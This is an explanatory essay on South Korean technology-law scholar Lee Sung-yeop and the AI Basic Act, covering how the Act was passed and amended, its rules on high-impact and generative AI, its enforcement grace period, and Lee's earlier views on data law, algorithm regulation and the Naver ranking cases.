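# Lee Sung-yeop on technology law and South Korea's AI Basic Act

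## Who Lee Sung-yeop is and what the AI Basic Act does

Lee Sung-yeop (이성엽) is a South Korean scholar of technology law and a professor at Korea University's Graduate School of Management of Technology in Seoul. He writes on personal data, online platforms, telecommunications and artificial intelligence, often in newspaper columns. Much of his recent work concerns the AI Basic Act, South Korea's framework law on AI. The National Assembly passed the act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. In December 2025, Lee called on the government to hold back enforcement.

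### From the ministry to the university

Lee studied law at Korea University and public administration at Seoul National University, attended the University of Minnesota Law School, and earned a doctorate in law from Seoul National University. He passed the 35th Administrative Examination, the competitive test South Korea uses to recruit its higher civil servants, and worked at the Ministry of Information and Communication and then at Kim & Chang, the country's largest law firm. He has taught at Korea University since 2017. These details come from an interview with Lee in The Asia Business Daily, *30% of the 16 Trillion KRW Global LegalTech Market to Receive Investment*, which dates the examination to 1992. An earlier profile by Choi, in *The Korean Data Law and Policy Association to Hold the 1st Regular*, gives 1991.

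So Lee has worked both for a ministry that wrote technology rules and for a firm whose clients had to follow them.

In January 2020, Lee became founding president of the Korea Data Law and Policy Association, an academic society that studies the use and protection of data. That month, the National Assembly amended the Data 3 Acts, three statutes on personal, network and credit information. The association cited the interest created by these amendments when it announced its first regular conference, where speakers discussed subjects including the right to data portability and consumer resistance to AI. By June 2020, the association had about 100 active members from law, economics, management, media studies and engineering.

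Lee still led the association in June 2024, but its president is now Sohn Seung-woo, who sat on the discussion panel at that first conference. The association has also added AI to its name. Lee has become president of a different body, the society for information and communications law (한국정보통신법학회), according to a June 2026 news report, *한국정보통신법학회, '인공지능법 연구' 출판 기념 세미나 개최* (박, 2026). He has also headed Korea University's Center for Technology Law and Policy, but it is less clear whether he still does, since press reports from 2026 identify him as the society's president.

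Lee's "Digital Transformation and Law", which Korea University Press published in 2021, collects 99 columns and short papers from the preceding five years under eight themes. The main themes are data, platforms and AI. *Data and Platforms, Vision of an ICT Innovation Nation*, in The Asia Business Daily, also mentions broadcasting and telecommunications, new industries, financial innovation and governance. As a collection of short pieces, the book is closer to a running commentary on policy than to a treatise.

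The second book, 인공지능법 연구 ("Studies in Artificial Intelligence Law"), came out in 2026 with Lee as editor and 31 experts contributing. At the launch seminar on 16 June, a lawyer from a large Seoul firm spoke on the Act's rules for high-impact AI, and a researcher from the Assembly's research service spoke on its transparency rules. Two other talks covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and "physical AI" such as robots. A vice minister from the Ministry of Science and ICT (the "science ministry" from here on), which administers the Act, sent a video message praising the book. *AI기본법부터 에이전틱·피지컬AI 법적 과제 논의장 열려* (박, 2026) reports that Lee said he hoped the seminar would help AI legislation settle in and develop. Remarks at a book launch are ceremonial and carry limited weight, but this one suggests that Lee objects to how and when the government applies the Act rather than to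 the Act itself.

### How the Act was passed and amended

South Korean politicians had been discussing an AI statute since 2021. The text that passed merged 19 bills that members had introduced after a new Assembly began its term in May 2024, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's client note *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024). The science and technology committee approved the merged text with support from both main parties, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*. On 26 December 2024 the full Assembly passed it by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. The vote was nearly unanimous despite the political turmoil of that month, when the same Assembly had impeached the president twelve days earlier. The government promulgated the law on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

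CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates the law's full name as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* in the title of its 2025 English version. The Korean word translated as "framework act" literally means "basic act", which is why both names are used.

A Korean basic act typically sets out goals, plans and institutions for a whole field of policy, and leaves most of the binding rules to other statutes. The AI Basic Act does that and also puts enforceable duties on companies. Lawyer Lee Kwang-wook's column for businesses, *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (이, 2026), describes it as both a basic law for promoting an industry and a regulatory law.

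The Assembly amended the Act before it was even in force. At the end of December 2025 members passed a set of changes that the government promulgated on 20 January 2026, two days ahead of the Act's own start. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a guide by an international law firm, lists the main ones:

- a new name, a larger membership and a wider mandate for the national AI committee, now the National AI Strategy Committee;
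- a definition of "training data";
- a legal basis for AI research institutes;
- stronger protection for groups vulnerable to AI when companies assess a system's impact.

The amended provisions took effect on 21 July 2026, along with a revised enforcement decree. They also introduced a scheme for confirming AI products for public procurement. Most of these changes help the industry, and companies' main duties stayed as the Assembly wrote them in 2024.

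### Promotion and regulation

Writers on AI law often contrast a European model built around fundamental rights with an American one built around industrial growth. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, a paper from a state research institute for health and welfare, 양 (2025) judges that South Korea's Act mixes the two and leans towards promotion. The number of articles in the Act also suggests this. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's (2026) contents list for the amended Act shows 17 articles in the chapter on developing AI technology and industry, while the duties of companies are in six articles elsewhere (31 to 36). This is a crude measure, since one article imposing a duty can cost a company more than ten articles of support are worth to it.

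To promote AI, the Act requires the science minister to draw up a master plan every three years with other ministries. The National AI Strategy Committee, chaired by the president and made up mostly of private-sector members, deliberates on policy. The Act also gives the government a legal basis for measures on training data and data centres, each covered by its own article, and on technical standards, start-ups, skilled workers, regional AI clusters and expansion abroad. Another article covers small and medium-sized firms, and the January 2026 amendment added one on help with the cost of using AI products and services. These provisions mostly authorise the state to plan and spend, and how much a given firm receives depends on later budgets and programmes.

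The regulatory side covers three kinds of AI, and the test is different for each:

| Kind of AI | What brings a system under the rules |
|---|---|
| High-impact AI | The field in which a company uses it, and how seriously it may affect people |
| Generative AI | Its output: text, sound, images or other content that imitates the structure of the input data |
| Very large models | The computing power that went into training, together with advanced technology and a level of risk that could seriously affect safety or basic rights |

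The categories overlap. A chatbot that runs on a generative model and screens job applicants would probably count as both generative and high-impact, and its provider would have to meet the duties for both categories.

Those duties fall on "AI business operators", which include both firms that develop AI and firms that build someone else's AI into their own product or service. Lee Kwang-wook gives the example of an online shop, which becomes an operator by connecting an outside company's language model to its customer-service chatbot. A company does not become an operator just because its staff summarise internal documents with a generative AI tool. Foreign operators above a certain size must appoint a representative in South Korea if they have no address there.

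Broadly, the Act requires operators to tell users about the AI, label what it generates and manage the risks of more consequential systems. Certain failures carry administrative fines of up to 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars). The Act bans no type of AI outright, whereas the EU AI Act of 2024 prohibits some uses.

### What counts as high-impact AI

The EU AI Act refers to "high-risk" systems, and Lee Sung-yeop used the same term when he discussed Korea's coming legislation in 2024. The Korean law uses "high-impact" instead, a term the lawmaker Lee Hae-min proposed.

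Article 2 contains the definition, and a system must meet two conditions. It must have the potential to affect human life, safety or fundamental rights significantly, and a company or public body must use it in one of the listed fields. In CSET's translation there are eleven entries, which come to the following:

- energy supply;
- the production of drinking water;
- the provision and running of health care services;
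- medical devices, including digital ones;
- the safe management of nuclear materials and facilities;
- the analysis of biometric information, such as faces, fingerprints, irises or palm veins, for criminal investigation or arrest;
- judgements or evaluations that weigh heavily on a person's rights and obligations, with hiring and loan assessment as the examples;
- the main operations of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems;
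- decisions by national or local government and public institutions that affect the public, for instance on whether someone qualifies for a service or what they must pay for it;
- the assessment of pupils from early childhood education through secondary school;
- any other field with a significant effect on life, physical safety or basic rights that a presidential decree adds.

The entries on energy, drinking water and medical devices each rely on a definition in an existing statute, so a company can look up what they cover. The entry on rights and obligations has no such definition, only two examples after "such as". Lee Kwang-wook also tells companies to look closely at AI in insurance screening, which the entry does not mention but could easily cover.

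The list covers the assessment of pupils but not of university students. It also covers hiring, but has no separate entry for an employer's use of AI to assign tasks or manage staff after hiring. Members of the small Progressive Party and others have proposed adding one in one of the nine amendment bills that lawmakers filed between 22 June and 3 August 2026, as 안 (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

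The first condition also requires judgement. A hospital's appointment reminder and its diagnostic software both operate in health care, but only the software is likely to affect life or safety significantly. Operators must assess this themselves before they offer a product, and they can ask the science ministry for official confirmation if they are unsure.

### Statute, decree and guidelines

Much of the argument over the Act, including Lee Sung-yeop's part in it, is about whether a rule belongs in the statute, the enforcement decree or the guidelines, which rank in that order under South Korean law. The National Assembly passes the statute. The government then issues an enforcement decree, a binding regulation that fills in what the statute leaves open. Under the constitution, the decree may regulate only matters that the statute delegates to it or that are necessary to carry the statute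 out. Ministries and public agencies publish guidelines that explain how they read the rules. The guidelines are not law in themselves, and a court may read the statute differently.

The statute is the hardest to change because amending it takes a vote of the National Assembly. The government can revise the decree on its own authority, and an agency can replace a guideline with even less formality.

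The duty to label AI-generated content appears at each of these levels. Article 31 of the statute requires operators to tell users in advance that a service runs on generative AI and to mark its output. The decree specifies how to do this and sets exceptions. For example, an operator can give the notice in its terms of use, in a manual or on the screen, and need not give it where the use of AI is already obvious. Guidelines from the National Information Society Agency, a public body, help companies apply these rules to their products. For high-impact AI, the statute similarly names ten fields and leaves the eleventh entry to the decree, which also sets the procedure for asking the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact.

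The Assembly left much of the detail to the decree and guidelines. When the Act passed, Shin & Kim warned clients that later rules would settle the exact scope of high-impact AI, as well as practical questions such as how a company must protect users or arrange for human oversight. The government promulgated the decree on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect, and the agency published its guidelines the day it took effect. Companies had seen drafts, but they did not have the final text for most of the year the Assembly had given them to prepare. This is the strongest factual support for delaying enforcement.

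Lee had worried about this division of labour long before South Korea had an AI statute. In June 2020 he told Kim, in *The First Step from IT Powerhouse to AI Powerhouse*, that the decrees under the Data 3 Acts had failed to carry out the statutes' purpose, and that companies that followed government guidelines still had no legal immunity.

More detailed rules from the government might not solve the problem. A researcher at the Korea Legislation Research Institute, quoted by DIGITIMES in August 2025, wanted clear definitions of who and what the AI Basic Act regulates, but some vagueness in the duties themselves to allow flexibility in practice. On this view, too much detail in decrees and guidelines could itself become overregulation. A small company without a legal department may well prefer a precise rule that is slightly too strict to a loose one it cannot interpret, while a large developer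 whose products change every few months might prefer the loose rule.

The AI Basic Act has the same rank as the laws on personal information, copyright and telecommunications, which continue to apply to AI. The authorities responsible for those laws keep their powers, so several regulators may oversee one product. In November 2026 Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, announced that the committee would set a direction, centred on the Act, for ministries to follow whenever they write or amend their own laws. Ha said the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화*).

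## Lee's earlier arguments on data law and algorithms

In June 2020, with the Data 3 Acts due to take effect on 5 August, Lee asked the government to hold off enforcing them for six months to a year. He made the request in his interview with Kim, where he also explained why he thought South Korea made too little use of its data. In December 2025, he similarly called for the government to hold back enforcement of the AI Basic Act.

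### The argument for using data

Lee credited a national push for computerisation in the 1990s with helping South Korea build its networks, game companies and web portals. He thought AI and data could bring a second leap, but Korean law treated personal data mainly as something to protect. A company that had collected data for one purpose needed new consent to use it for another. In Lee's view, this emphasis on privacy explained why South Korea, which had led Japan in IT, had fallen behind it in the data business, and why big-data analysis and AI had made little progress.

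The amendments relaxed the consent rule in two ways. Companies no longer needed consent to use pseudonymised data, which can be traced to a person only with additional information. They could also put ordinary personal data to a new use without fresh consent if that use was reasonably related to the original one. The amendments also made it possible to combine data held by different institutions.

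Lee gives the example of a company that collects pulse, exercise and sleep data through wearable devices. It pseudonymises these records along with details such as sex, age and weight, and uses them to suggest exercise programmes. He adds that health check-up records combined with genetic data could show who is vulnerable to a disease.

Pseudonymised records can show which programmes suit which kinds of people, but Lee's example does not address how the company could send a programme to a particular wearer. The company has to know who that wearer is, and it is not allowed to find out by re-identifying the records. It needs the wearer's own data and a separate legal basis, such as consent. The same applies to targeted marketing, which Lee also lists as a benefit. So the amendments did more for research than for personalised services.

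To show that South Korea had fallen behind, Lee compares it with three competitors. American companies, he says, built businesses on personal data without separate legal restrictions. When they need consent, they can obtain it broadly or afterwards. Companies that cause harm pay damages, or face criminal penalties if the wrongdoing was intentional. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, protects personal data but also aims to let it move freely within a single market. Japan set up a data protection commission in January 2016 and quickly created a category of anonymised data for companies to use. In Jo's *ICT is a Strong Nation, Data is a Backward Nation*, an article from the same month, Lee adds China and credits both it and the US with "negative" regulation, which allows new services unless they fall under a specific prohibition.

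Europe's GDPR is one of the world's strictest privacy laws, so if Europe was ahead of South Korea, strictness alone cannot explain South Korea's lag. The US and China also had much larger home markets than South Korea. Lee gives no figures for how far ahead Europe, the US or China was.

Lee sums up his position with the analogy that a country should not give up the usefulness of cars for fear of accidents. This is an argument against banning the use of data, but hardly anyone was proposing a ban. The analogy is as compatible with advance controls as with penalties after a crash, since states also license drivers and inspect vehicles before they go on the road.

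### Protecting companies that follow the rules

Lee's argument about legal uncertainty is better supported. He had complained that government guidelines gave companies no immunity, and Jo describes what this meant in practice. In 2016 ministries issued guidelines on removing identifying details from personal data. Civic groups later filed criminal complaints against 20 companies that had relied on the guidelines, including Hyundai Motor, SK Telecom and Samsung Life Insurance, and against four institutions. The case was not dismissed until March 2020. In another case, a pharmaceutical company that had collected encrypted prescription records was acquitted after six years of litigation.

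The draft decree under the amended privacy law risked adding to the uncertainty. It required companies to meet all four of its conditions for using personal data without new consent, including loosely defined tests such as "substantial relevance". After criticism, the government postponed the decree and considered removing the word "all".

Lee proposed clear guidelines and an assurance that companies following them would face no legal risk. He also wanted enforcement suspended and a body set up to interpret unclear rules authoritatively. He developed this last idea at a July 2020 roundtable, reported in Asia Economy's *"Data Agency Is Inefficient," Critics Say*. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's privacy regulator, was about to become a full government ministry. Lee wanted it to set up expert committees to collect and decide doubtful cases, so that the decisions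 could serve as precedents. Son Do-il, a lawyer on the same panel, questioned whether an enforcement decree should spell out every detail.

None of these measures would have fully protected the companies in the 2016 dispute. The complaints went to prosecutors, who could have acted on them even if the responsible ministry had suspended its own enforcement. Guidelines do not bind the courts, so only a statute could have given companies the immunity Lee wanted.

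Lee answered worries about privacy by pointing to the penalties. A company that processed pseudonymised data to identify someone risked a fine of up to 3% of its total sales, and poor security or record-keeping could bring criminal penalties. He called these penalties strong by international standards, though the GDPR already allowed fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. At the roundtable, another panellist, Lee Ji-eun of Kim & Chang, wanted to base the fine only on sales connected with the violation. That change would have weakened Lee Sung-yeop's argument, since he relied on the size of the penalty to justify freer use of the data.

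After large data breaches at telecoms companies, banks and platforms, the Assembly passed an amendment in February 2026 that raised the maximum fine from 3% to 10% of revenue for repeated or serious infringements, according to Chambers' *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session* (2026). A client note from the law firm Hwawoo gives as examples repeated violations within three years through intent or gross negligence, and harm to ten million people or more. The higher maximum has applied since 11 September 2026. The breaches also point to a limit of Lee's approach, because a heavy fine may well deter a company from re-identifying people on purpose but does less to prevent unintended leaks.

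Lee was also cautious about politicians' proposal for a single data agency. The financial regulator handled financial data, the health ministry medical data and the transport ministry traffic data, and he thought it impossible to separate each kind of data from the policy around it. He could accept an agency under the science ministry that built shared foundations for using data, but he first wanted to see how well the existing bodies cooperated.

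### Personal data and AI training in 2026

Pseudonymisation works better for tables of health or purchase records than for the video, speech and free text used to train current AI, which can lose much of their training value once a company removes whatever might identify someone. The Korea Legislation Research Institute reported in *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing in AI* (2025) that developers named the lack of a clear legal basis other than consent as their greatest difficulty.

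The PIPC first responded with guidelines, advising in July 2024 that developers could train on publicly available personal data if their legitimate interests clearly outweighed the rights of the people concerned. It published a guide to generative AI in August 2025. On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly went further and amended the privacy law. The PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) explains that companies will be able to develop AI with personal data they lawfully collected for another purpose, without asking for consent again. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation.

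A company must first obtain the PIPC's approval for its particular project. BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out what it has to show:

- anonymised or pseudonymised data would make the AI technology difficult to develop;
- the company has put the required safeguards in place;
- the project's purposes include a public or social benefit or the protection of people's interests, and the risk of unjustified harm to anyone's interests is manifestly low.

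The commission also decides which provisions of the privacy law to set aside for the project, and it must halt the processing if the company stops meeting the conditions. The exception does not cover collecting new data or passing data to third parties.

The amendment only partly delivers what Lee asked for in 2020. Companies get a decision from the regulator before they commit themselves, which comes close to the authoritative interpreter he wanted. But the use remains unlawful until the regulator permits it, which is the reverse of the "negative" regulation he admired. Min (2026), in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, objects that the amendment moves the decision from accountable companies to the PIPC, and asks who will supervise the PIPC. KLRI reports that some question why companies need original data when the law already lets them use pseudonymised data. The institute itself expects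 most companies to struggle to prove that pseudonymised data is not enough, and warns that the PIPC will need more staff to review applications.

On 26 June 2026, Lee Hoon-ki of the Democratic Party and other members introduced a separate bill on non-personal data. 안 reports that it would add to the AI Basic Act the principle that developers may use such data to build and train AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act* (2026) describes its aim as clarifying the legal basis for this use. The bill was still before the Assembly in August. Permitting use by default is closer to what Lee Sung-yeop argued for in 2020, but "non-personal" data can include novels, songs and news photographs. Copying these for training may infringe copyright, and South Korean law has no exception for text and data mining, as Kang and Heo (2026) note in *Intellectual Property 2026*. A general principle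 in the AI Basic Act would not necessarily protect a developer from a copyright claim.

### The 2021 column on algorithms

Lee wrote about the regulation of algorithms in a June 2021 newspaper column, *The Legitimacy of Regulatory Logic for AI Algorithms*. Politicians suspected web portals of slanting their news recommendations, and legislators had responded with bills on algorithms more generally. Some would have required online marketplaces to disclose how they rank products, or internet companies to submit their algorithms to the government. Lee starts from the premise that an algorithm is a way of making business decisions, which a company is normally free to make.

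Lee doubts that a law can define the fairness that the bills' supporters wanted. He distinguishes deliberate bias from bias that an algorithm picks up from its training data. He argues that companies have no incentive to introduce deliberate bias, because they use algorithms to satisfy users and a biased one would satisfy them less. Correcting unintended bias means building some special purpose into the algorithm, which can start a new dispute about fairness. Since people do not agree on a standard of fairness and every design involves human judgement, he thinks the most workable course is for companies to explain to users and business partners how their algorithms work.

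Supporters also wanted transparency. Lee accepts that the state owes citizens transparency because it exercises their power, and that the influence of large platforms has led people to demand it from companies too. But he argues that most corporate algorithms are trade secrets, which the law protects to encourage research. Companies also change them so often that an inspection may reveal little about how they work a few months later.

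These objections apply more strongly to publishing an algorithm than to letting a regulator inspect it confidentially. A regulator can examine the algorithm without showing it to competitors, and can ask for the history of changes as well as the current version.

Lee concedes that platforms with enormous influence need some outside control. He leaves three options open: legal requirements in advance, legal measures afterwards such as explanations and a right to object, and self-regulation. He says the choice should depend on what is feasible and on the competitiveness of South Korean technology companies.

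### The Naver cases

When Lee's column appeared, the Fair Trade Commission, South Korea's competition authority, had already accused Naver of deliberately biasing its algorithm, which Lee thought companies had no reason to do. Naver runs the country's dominant search portal and a shopping service that compares products from many online marketplaces, including Naver's own, Smart Store. In January 2021 the commission fined Naver 26.6 billion won for changing the shopping service's ranking between 2012 and 2020 to favour Smart Store sellers, according to IFLR's *Naver Shopping Prevails in Supreme Court Appeal Regarding Alleged Search Algorithm Self-Preferencing*. Asia Economy's *Naver Responds to Fair Trade Commission Fine* reports Naver's defence that it had improved the algorithm over 50 times to keep results diverse and give small businesses exposure.

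The Seoul High Court upheld the fine in December 2022. On 16 October 2025 the Supreme Court (대법원) set that ruling aside in *2023두32709 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (2025). It held that even a dominant platform has no general duty to treat rivals' products like its own, and need not disclose the business strategy behind its ranking. The commission had to prove a concrete risk to competition and an intention to restrict it. But rival marketplaces had kept growing, and strong newcomers had entered the market. On intent, the court objected that the commission had picked out five changes that favoured Naver from dozens made over the period. The case went back to the High Court, where hearings resumed on 30 April 2026, according to *Naver self-preferencing case resumes in South Korea after Supreme Court remand* (Jenny Lee, 2026).

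A second case concerned video search, where Naver had given extra weight to some of its own videos. The High Court cancelled the fine in February 2023 but accepted that the weighting misled users. The Supreme Court rejected that finding too in November 2025, in *2023두38219 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (2025). Naver had favoured only videos that passed an extra internal review, which might have benefited viewers. The commission also had not shown that anyone thought the videos were markedly better than they were.

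The rulings support Lee's view that companies should have wide freedom to design their algorithms, but not his claim about incentives. In the shopping case, the Supreme Court did not overturn the finding that Naver had treated Smart Store sellers more favourably, and disputed only whether this was unlawful. A platform that also earns money from the products it ranks has a reason to promote them, even if this serves users somewhat less well.

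Lee might reply that users would notice and go elsewhere. The Fair Trade Commission has since tested this in a randomised experiment with 3,072 consumers, which 서 (2026) reports in *가격 10% 더 비싼데 검색 상단에 노출되니 구매율 '쑥'*. When the platform put its own product at the top of the results, priced 10% higher but otherwise identical, the share of people buying it rose by about 34 percentage points, and the share buying the competing product it displaced fell by about 32 points. Buyers of the more expensive product did not notice the loss, and tended to report more satisfaction and more trust in the ranking. The commission has an interest in this result because it has lost twice in the Supreme Court, and the experiment cannot show what Naver's customers experienced, but it undercuts the assumption that bias makes users less satisfied.

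The experiment also bears on Lee's preferred remedy of explaining algorithms to users. Only 10.7% of participants looked at the notice on how the platform sorted its results. Those who did were about 18 percentage points less likely to buy the more expensive product, though people who read such notices may already be more careful shoppers. A label on the platform's own product backfired, raising purchases of that product by a further 4.5 percentage points.

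## The case for minimum regulation: high-impact AI, labelling and penalties

In June 2024, six months before the AI Basic Act passed, Lee described the AI law he wanted in a written interview in The Asia Business Daily, which was mostly about legal technology. He said South Korea had concentrated on promoting the AI industry and had relied on ethics codes and guidelines to deal with the risks. He thought the industry now needed legal support quickly because its competitiveness was weak. He also wanted the law to include "minimum regulation": measures to make high-risk AI safe and reliable, including duties of notice and disclosure for generative AI.

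The Assembly enacted both, so Lee had accepted in advance the two kinds of duty at the centre of the later dispute. The Act also adds safety duties for very large models, which were not on his list, but these have little effect on Korean developers for now. The threshold is 10²⁶ computing operations in training, and no Korean model had reached it by early 2026, according to *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026). Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University and a member of the National AI Strategy Committee, is critical of much of the Act.

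The science ministry at first wanted something closer to the "negative" regulation Lee praised in 2020. It tried to keep the bill's clause declaring that the state would allow AI first and regulate later. Park recounts that civic groups opposed the clause, the National Human Rights Commission recommended removing it in 2023, and the new Assembly left it out. Lee does not mention the clause in his interview. He asked for a small set of duties, a more modest demand than a general presumption in favour of new technology.

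It is harder to tell how much regulation Lee would consider the minimum. The phrase alone is little help, because by September 2025 the ministry was also promising "minimum necessary regulation", as The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported. Lee does not seem to have commented publicly on which fields should count as high-impact, or on particular provisions of the enforcement decree, so whether the details match his idea of a minimum can only be inferred.

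### A hiring tool under the Act

Park uses the example of software that screens job applicants. One company develops it, a start-up resells it unchanged, and an employer uses it.

The operator has to assess whether the software is high-impact before offering it. The statute names hiring as an example of high-impact AI, but the ministry's guideline counts only fully automated hiring. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* explains that the ministry considers the AI controllable if a person takes part in the final decision. The guideline therefore counts software that rejects applicants on its own as high-impact, but generally not software that ranks them for a recruiter.

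This line is simple to apply, but it does not match the risk very closely. If a thousand people apply and the recruiter reads only the top twenty applications, a human makes the final choice among those twenty, but the software has in effect rejected the other 980. The guideline is broader for loans, where it covers certain reviews that AI significantly affects, even if a person signs them off. Lee Kwang-wook (이, 2026) tells businesses to look closely at any hiring AI that makes a decision or significantly influences one. This is safer because a court does not have to follow the guideline.

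If an operator asks the ministry to confirm whether its AI is high-impact, the ministry may consult a specialist committee. The ministry expects few products to qualify at present. Its main example is self-driving cars that need no human driver in the conditions they are built for. It describes the high-impact rules as preparation for future risks.

If the hiring software does qualify, these duties follow:

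| Duty | What the operator has to do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Tell users that the product runs on high-impact AI | Binding |
| Risk management | Draw up and operate a plan | Binding |
| Explanation | Plan how to explain the results, the main criteria behind them and the training data in outline | Binding, but for results only as far as is technically feasible |
| User protection | Draw up and operate a plan | Binding |
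| Human oversight | Assign people to manage and supervise the AI | Binding |
| Records | Keep documents that show what it did for safety and reliability | Binding |
| Impact assessment | Assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before launch | Effort only |

The developer and the reseller share the binding duties. Under the ministry's guidelines, both manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records. The developer makes the results explainable and prepares the overview of the training data, while the reseller writes the explanation policy and carries it out.

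The employer has none of these duties. The ministry treats a company that uses AI in its own business as a "user", the group the Act protects, so the notice and the user protection plan benefit the employer. The applicant is only an "affected person", and only the impact assessment requires anyone to consider how the software affects applicants' rights. Yet the operator need only make an effort to carry out an assessment, and the ministry cannot order a company to do so or fine it for failing to. The main incentive is commercial, because public bodies must give priority to assessed products.

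The ministry's guidelines recommend taking affected people into account, but this has no clear basis in the statute. Park also points out that a reseller never meets the applicants and has to imagine how employers will use the product. He would assign the assessment to the organisations that use AI on people, starting with public bodies.

The ministry has limited regulation mainly by narrowing which systems and companies the rules cover. A start-up that is still covered faces considerable paperwork, some of it about decisions that the employer makes. A regime closer to a true minimum would place each duty on whoever can carry it out. Lee did not discuss this in the interview.

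### Labels for AI-generated content

One paragraph of Article 31 covers marking AI output in general. Another requires the operator to identify sound, images and video that are hard to tell from the real thing, in a way that users can clearly recognise. Park regards the overlap between the two paragraphs as a drafting error, which the ministry has tried to work around in the decree and guidelines.

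For ordinary output, the rules depend on where people see it. Inside a service, a chatbot operator can display a notice before use or a logo on the screen, and a game operator can notify players at login or mark the game's AI characters. The rules are stricter if users can download or share the content. The operator must then add either a mark that people can see or hear, or a machine-readable mark, such as metadata, along with a text or audio message.

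Realistic content must carry a mark that people can perceive, and the operator must consider the audience's age. An invisible watermark is enough for an AI-drawn webtoon, but not for a convincing fake video of a politician. If the realistic content is part of an artistic work, the operator may place the label where it does not spoil the work's exhibition or enjoyment.

The duty to label does not apply to the people who make most deepfakes. A person who generates a video with an AI tool and puts it in their own content counts as a user, as the law firm Shin & Kim explains, and users have no such duty. Start-ups had complained about this in April 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*. They gave the example of a company that supplies AI video editing to a film producer. The supplier has to tell the producer about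 the AI, but the producer does not have to tell the audience. The start-ups also feared that the supplier would be liable if the producer removed the watermark, and they wanted the duty to fall on the business closest to the final viewer.

안 reports that two bills from July 2026 would change the labelling duty. One, from Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and others, would exempt simple editing help, such as generating a background or correcting colours. The other, from Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party, would require developers to add machine-readable marks and the services built on their models to add visible ones. This division of duties is clearer than the present rule, but it still seems to leave out the film producer.

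Lee called for notice duties without saying who should bear them or what form they should take. Few participants in the Fair Trade Commission's shopping experiment looked at the notice, which is a reason not to expect much from general notices. The decree lets operators put the general notice about AI in their terms of use, which probably even fewer people read. A mark on the image itself is harder to miss, but Park notes that anyone can crop it out.

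### From complaint to fine

Article 40 allows the ministry to open a fact-finding investigation when it suspects a breach, and a complaint can be enough to start one. The ministry may demand documents and inspect the company. If it finds a breach, it can order the company to correct the breach or to suspend a service that threatens safety.

Fines usually come at the end of this process. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a guide by an American law firm, lists four grounds for a fine of up to 30 million won: failing to tell users about the AI, failing to appoint a representative in South Korea, disobeying a corrective order, and refusing an inspection. A developer without a risk management plan would therefore face a fine only if it ignored an order to write one, while a company that omits the advance notice can be fined without first receiving an order.

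A fine of 30 million won is trivial for a large platform, and even start-ups seem to worry more about being investigated. One start-up told the ministry in April 2025 that dealing with a malicious complaint could take enough staff time to destroy a company with no legal department. An official at an internet company said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *New sweeping AI law leaves tech industry unsure, unprepared* (2025) that an investigation could damage trust in a brand whatever its outcome.

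South Korean companies had some reason for this fear. Civic groups filed criminal complaints against 20 companies over the 2016 data guidelines, and they dragged on until March 2020. Prosecutors handled those complaints, but under the AI Basic Act the science ministry controls the investigation, the order and the fine, so its promise of restraint is more reliable.

 

### Lee's proposal and the grace period

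In the same Korea JoongAng Daily article, published in late December 2025, Lee said regulators should consider "postponing everything from [fact] finding to enforcement" if no serious AI risk arises from intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The newspaper translated the article from Korean with the help of generative AI, so the exact wording of the condition may not be reliable.

Read literally, the condition is demanding because it requires both serious risk and deliberate or grossly negligent conduct. The ministry would often need to investigate to establish such conduct, yet investigation is one of the things Lee wanted to postpone. His proposal could still work if the ministry acted only on complaints that already contained strong evidence, but harder cases would go unexamined.

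The government was already planning part of what he asked for. In April 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT told start-ups that the decree might allow exceptions to investigations. Its September draft included a guidance period before fines, and in November it announced that this period would last at least a year. When the Act took effect, the grace period covered both fines and investigations. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* explains that the ministry generally defers both, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations.

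The result is close to Lee's proposal, but the exceptions differ. Suppose a hiring tool rejects women because its developer was careless, but not grossly negligent, in overlooking a bias in the training data. Lee's condition would postpone any action, whereas the ministry's exception would let it investigate a violation of human rights. Now suppose a company knowingly sells a dangerous product that has not yet hurt anyone. The ministry could step in under Lee's condition, which refers to risk, but perhaps not under its own exception, which, according to Digital Today, applies when serious problems occur.

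Neither version suspends the duties. Companies have had to comply since 22 January 2026, but during the grace period the ministry will usually not pursue those that fail to. Postponing the duties would have required an amendment. Hwang Jung-a, a lawmaker and former scientist, introduced a bill in April 2025 to delay enforcement by three years, but it did not win enough support in committee.

### The comparison with Europe

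Lee supported his proposal by pointing to the EU AI Act, which requires conformity assessments to check that high-risk AI systems meet its legal requirements. He said the European Commission had delayed these assessments after concluding that guidelines and institutions were not ready.

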